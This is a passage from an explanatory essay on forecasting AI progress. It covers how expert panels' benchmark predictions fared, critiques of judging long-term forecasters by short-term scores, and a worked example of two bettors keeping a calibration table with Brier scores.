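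The institute's later panels have also underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was still wrong, but the small number of problems made the error look larger than it was.

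In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open. The panel had started from 1.5 hours, so most of the increase it expected over eight months appeared in less than one.

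The direction of error has depended heavily on who made the forecasts. People who made bold public predictions usually predicted faster progress than occurred, and so did the *AI 2027* story. General panels of experts and superforecasters predicted slower progress than occurred. AI Digest's respondents, who were enthusiasts but all answered the same questions, came close on most benchmarks and were far too low on revenue. Ana therefore can't correct her forecasts by assuming that people always overestimate or always underestimate AI.

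### Short-term scores and long-term judgement

Some forecasters doubt that any of this helps much in predicting the next twenty years. Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who practise on short-term questions may learn habits that fail on long-term ones. For example, they learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, which may be wrong over decades.

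Sempere's example is a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Someone who says 0% every year will have a slightly better record than someone who correctly says 2%, until the catastrophe happens. The chance that it hasn't happened after 20 years is

0.98²⁰ = 67%

and it stays above one half for 34 years. For most of a career, then, the wrong forecaster is more likely than not to be ahead.

The 2022 tournament supports part of this view. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same on benchmark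 questions as people who expected it later. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that three members of the project, which is known for its short timelines, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those ranks reflect their skill on these questions and don't show that their timelines are right.

Short-term accuracy may still be useful despite these findings. If two camps give similar answers about next year, their scores will be similar whichever is right about 2050. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem, which no scoring rule can solve. In the tournament, only a few of the 38 resolved questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants differed little in accuracy, so a weak connection would have been hard to detect. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that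 AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Predicting no change is also a poor strategy where things change fast. On the seven AI Digest questions, it would have beaten the median forecast only on public concern. Bettors can expose its failures by scoring it alongside their own forecasts and using epistemic credit as well as the Brier score. In Sempere's example, a forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 2% chance each year loses about 18% of their relative weight over ten years without one, but a forecaster who gives it 0% loses all of theirs when it happens.

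The sceptics have a stronger case about very long forecasts. Sempere quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. He also cites a 2023 study as counterevidence, in which forecasts of slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead had a Brier score of 0.07. That is a good score, but if only 7.5% of the events happened, anyone who said 7.5% every time would have matched it. A good short-term record is a reason to trust someone's next short-term forecast and to listen to their argument about 2045, but it doesn't show how much to believe that argument.

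### The record Ana and Ben should keep

Ana and Ben should keep one shared table and include the questions they rejected as bets. They dropped the question about a score of 170 because they nearly agreed on it, but it is still a useful test of calibration.

| Question | Ana | Ben | No change | Trend | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ECI score of 190 or more at the end of 2027 | 50% | 16% | 1% | 31% | $100 against $300 |
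| Top ECI score of 170 or more at the end of 2027 | 99% | 93% | 1% | 98% | None, too close |
| A novel written by AI wins a major prize by the end of 2027 | 15% | 3% | 1% | – | None |
| AI does most AI research by the end of 2030 | 60% | 20% | 1% | – | None |

The trend column uses a median of 186, from extending the recent rise in the index, and the same spread of 8 points as Ana's and Ben's forecasts. The no-change column uses 1% instead of 0% so that one failure badly damages its score but not beyond recovery. If the top score ends at 188, Ben's Brier score on the first question will be 0.03, Ana's 0.25 and the trend's 0.10. Ben's score will be better than Ana's and the trend's but worse than the no-change forecast's. On the second question, the no-change forecast will score 0.98.

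Each row should also include the date of the forecasts, the full terms, a sentence of reasoning from each person and, later, the result and who decided it. Each person should write down their probability before seeing the other's or discussing odds. If Ana changes her mind, she adds a new row and leaves the old one unchanged. When they settle a question, they should note whether the loser was wrong about AI, the test or the wording, since each mistake calls for a different remedy.

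Bettors need questions that settle quickly to fill a calibration table. Twenty questions every three months, on subjects as unrelated as they can find, would give them 80 in a year. Every six months, they should group the settled forecasts by probability, calculate how often the predicted events happened in each group, and split the Brier scores into their components. The groups should cover wide ranges of probability at first.

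Ana can then adjust her forecasts, but not by the whole apparent error. In her invented record, she was right 70% of the time with an average confidence of 80%, and luck could explain the gap. She can sensibly start by correcting for half of it, saying 85% where she would have said 90%, and 65% where she would have said 70%. If her next forty forecasts show the same gap as the first forty, she can correct for all of it.
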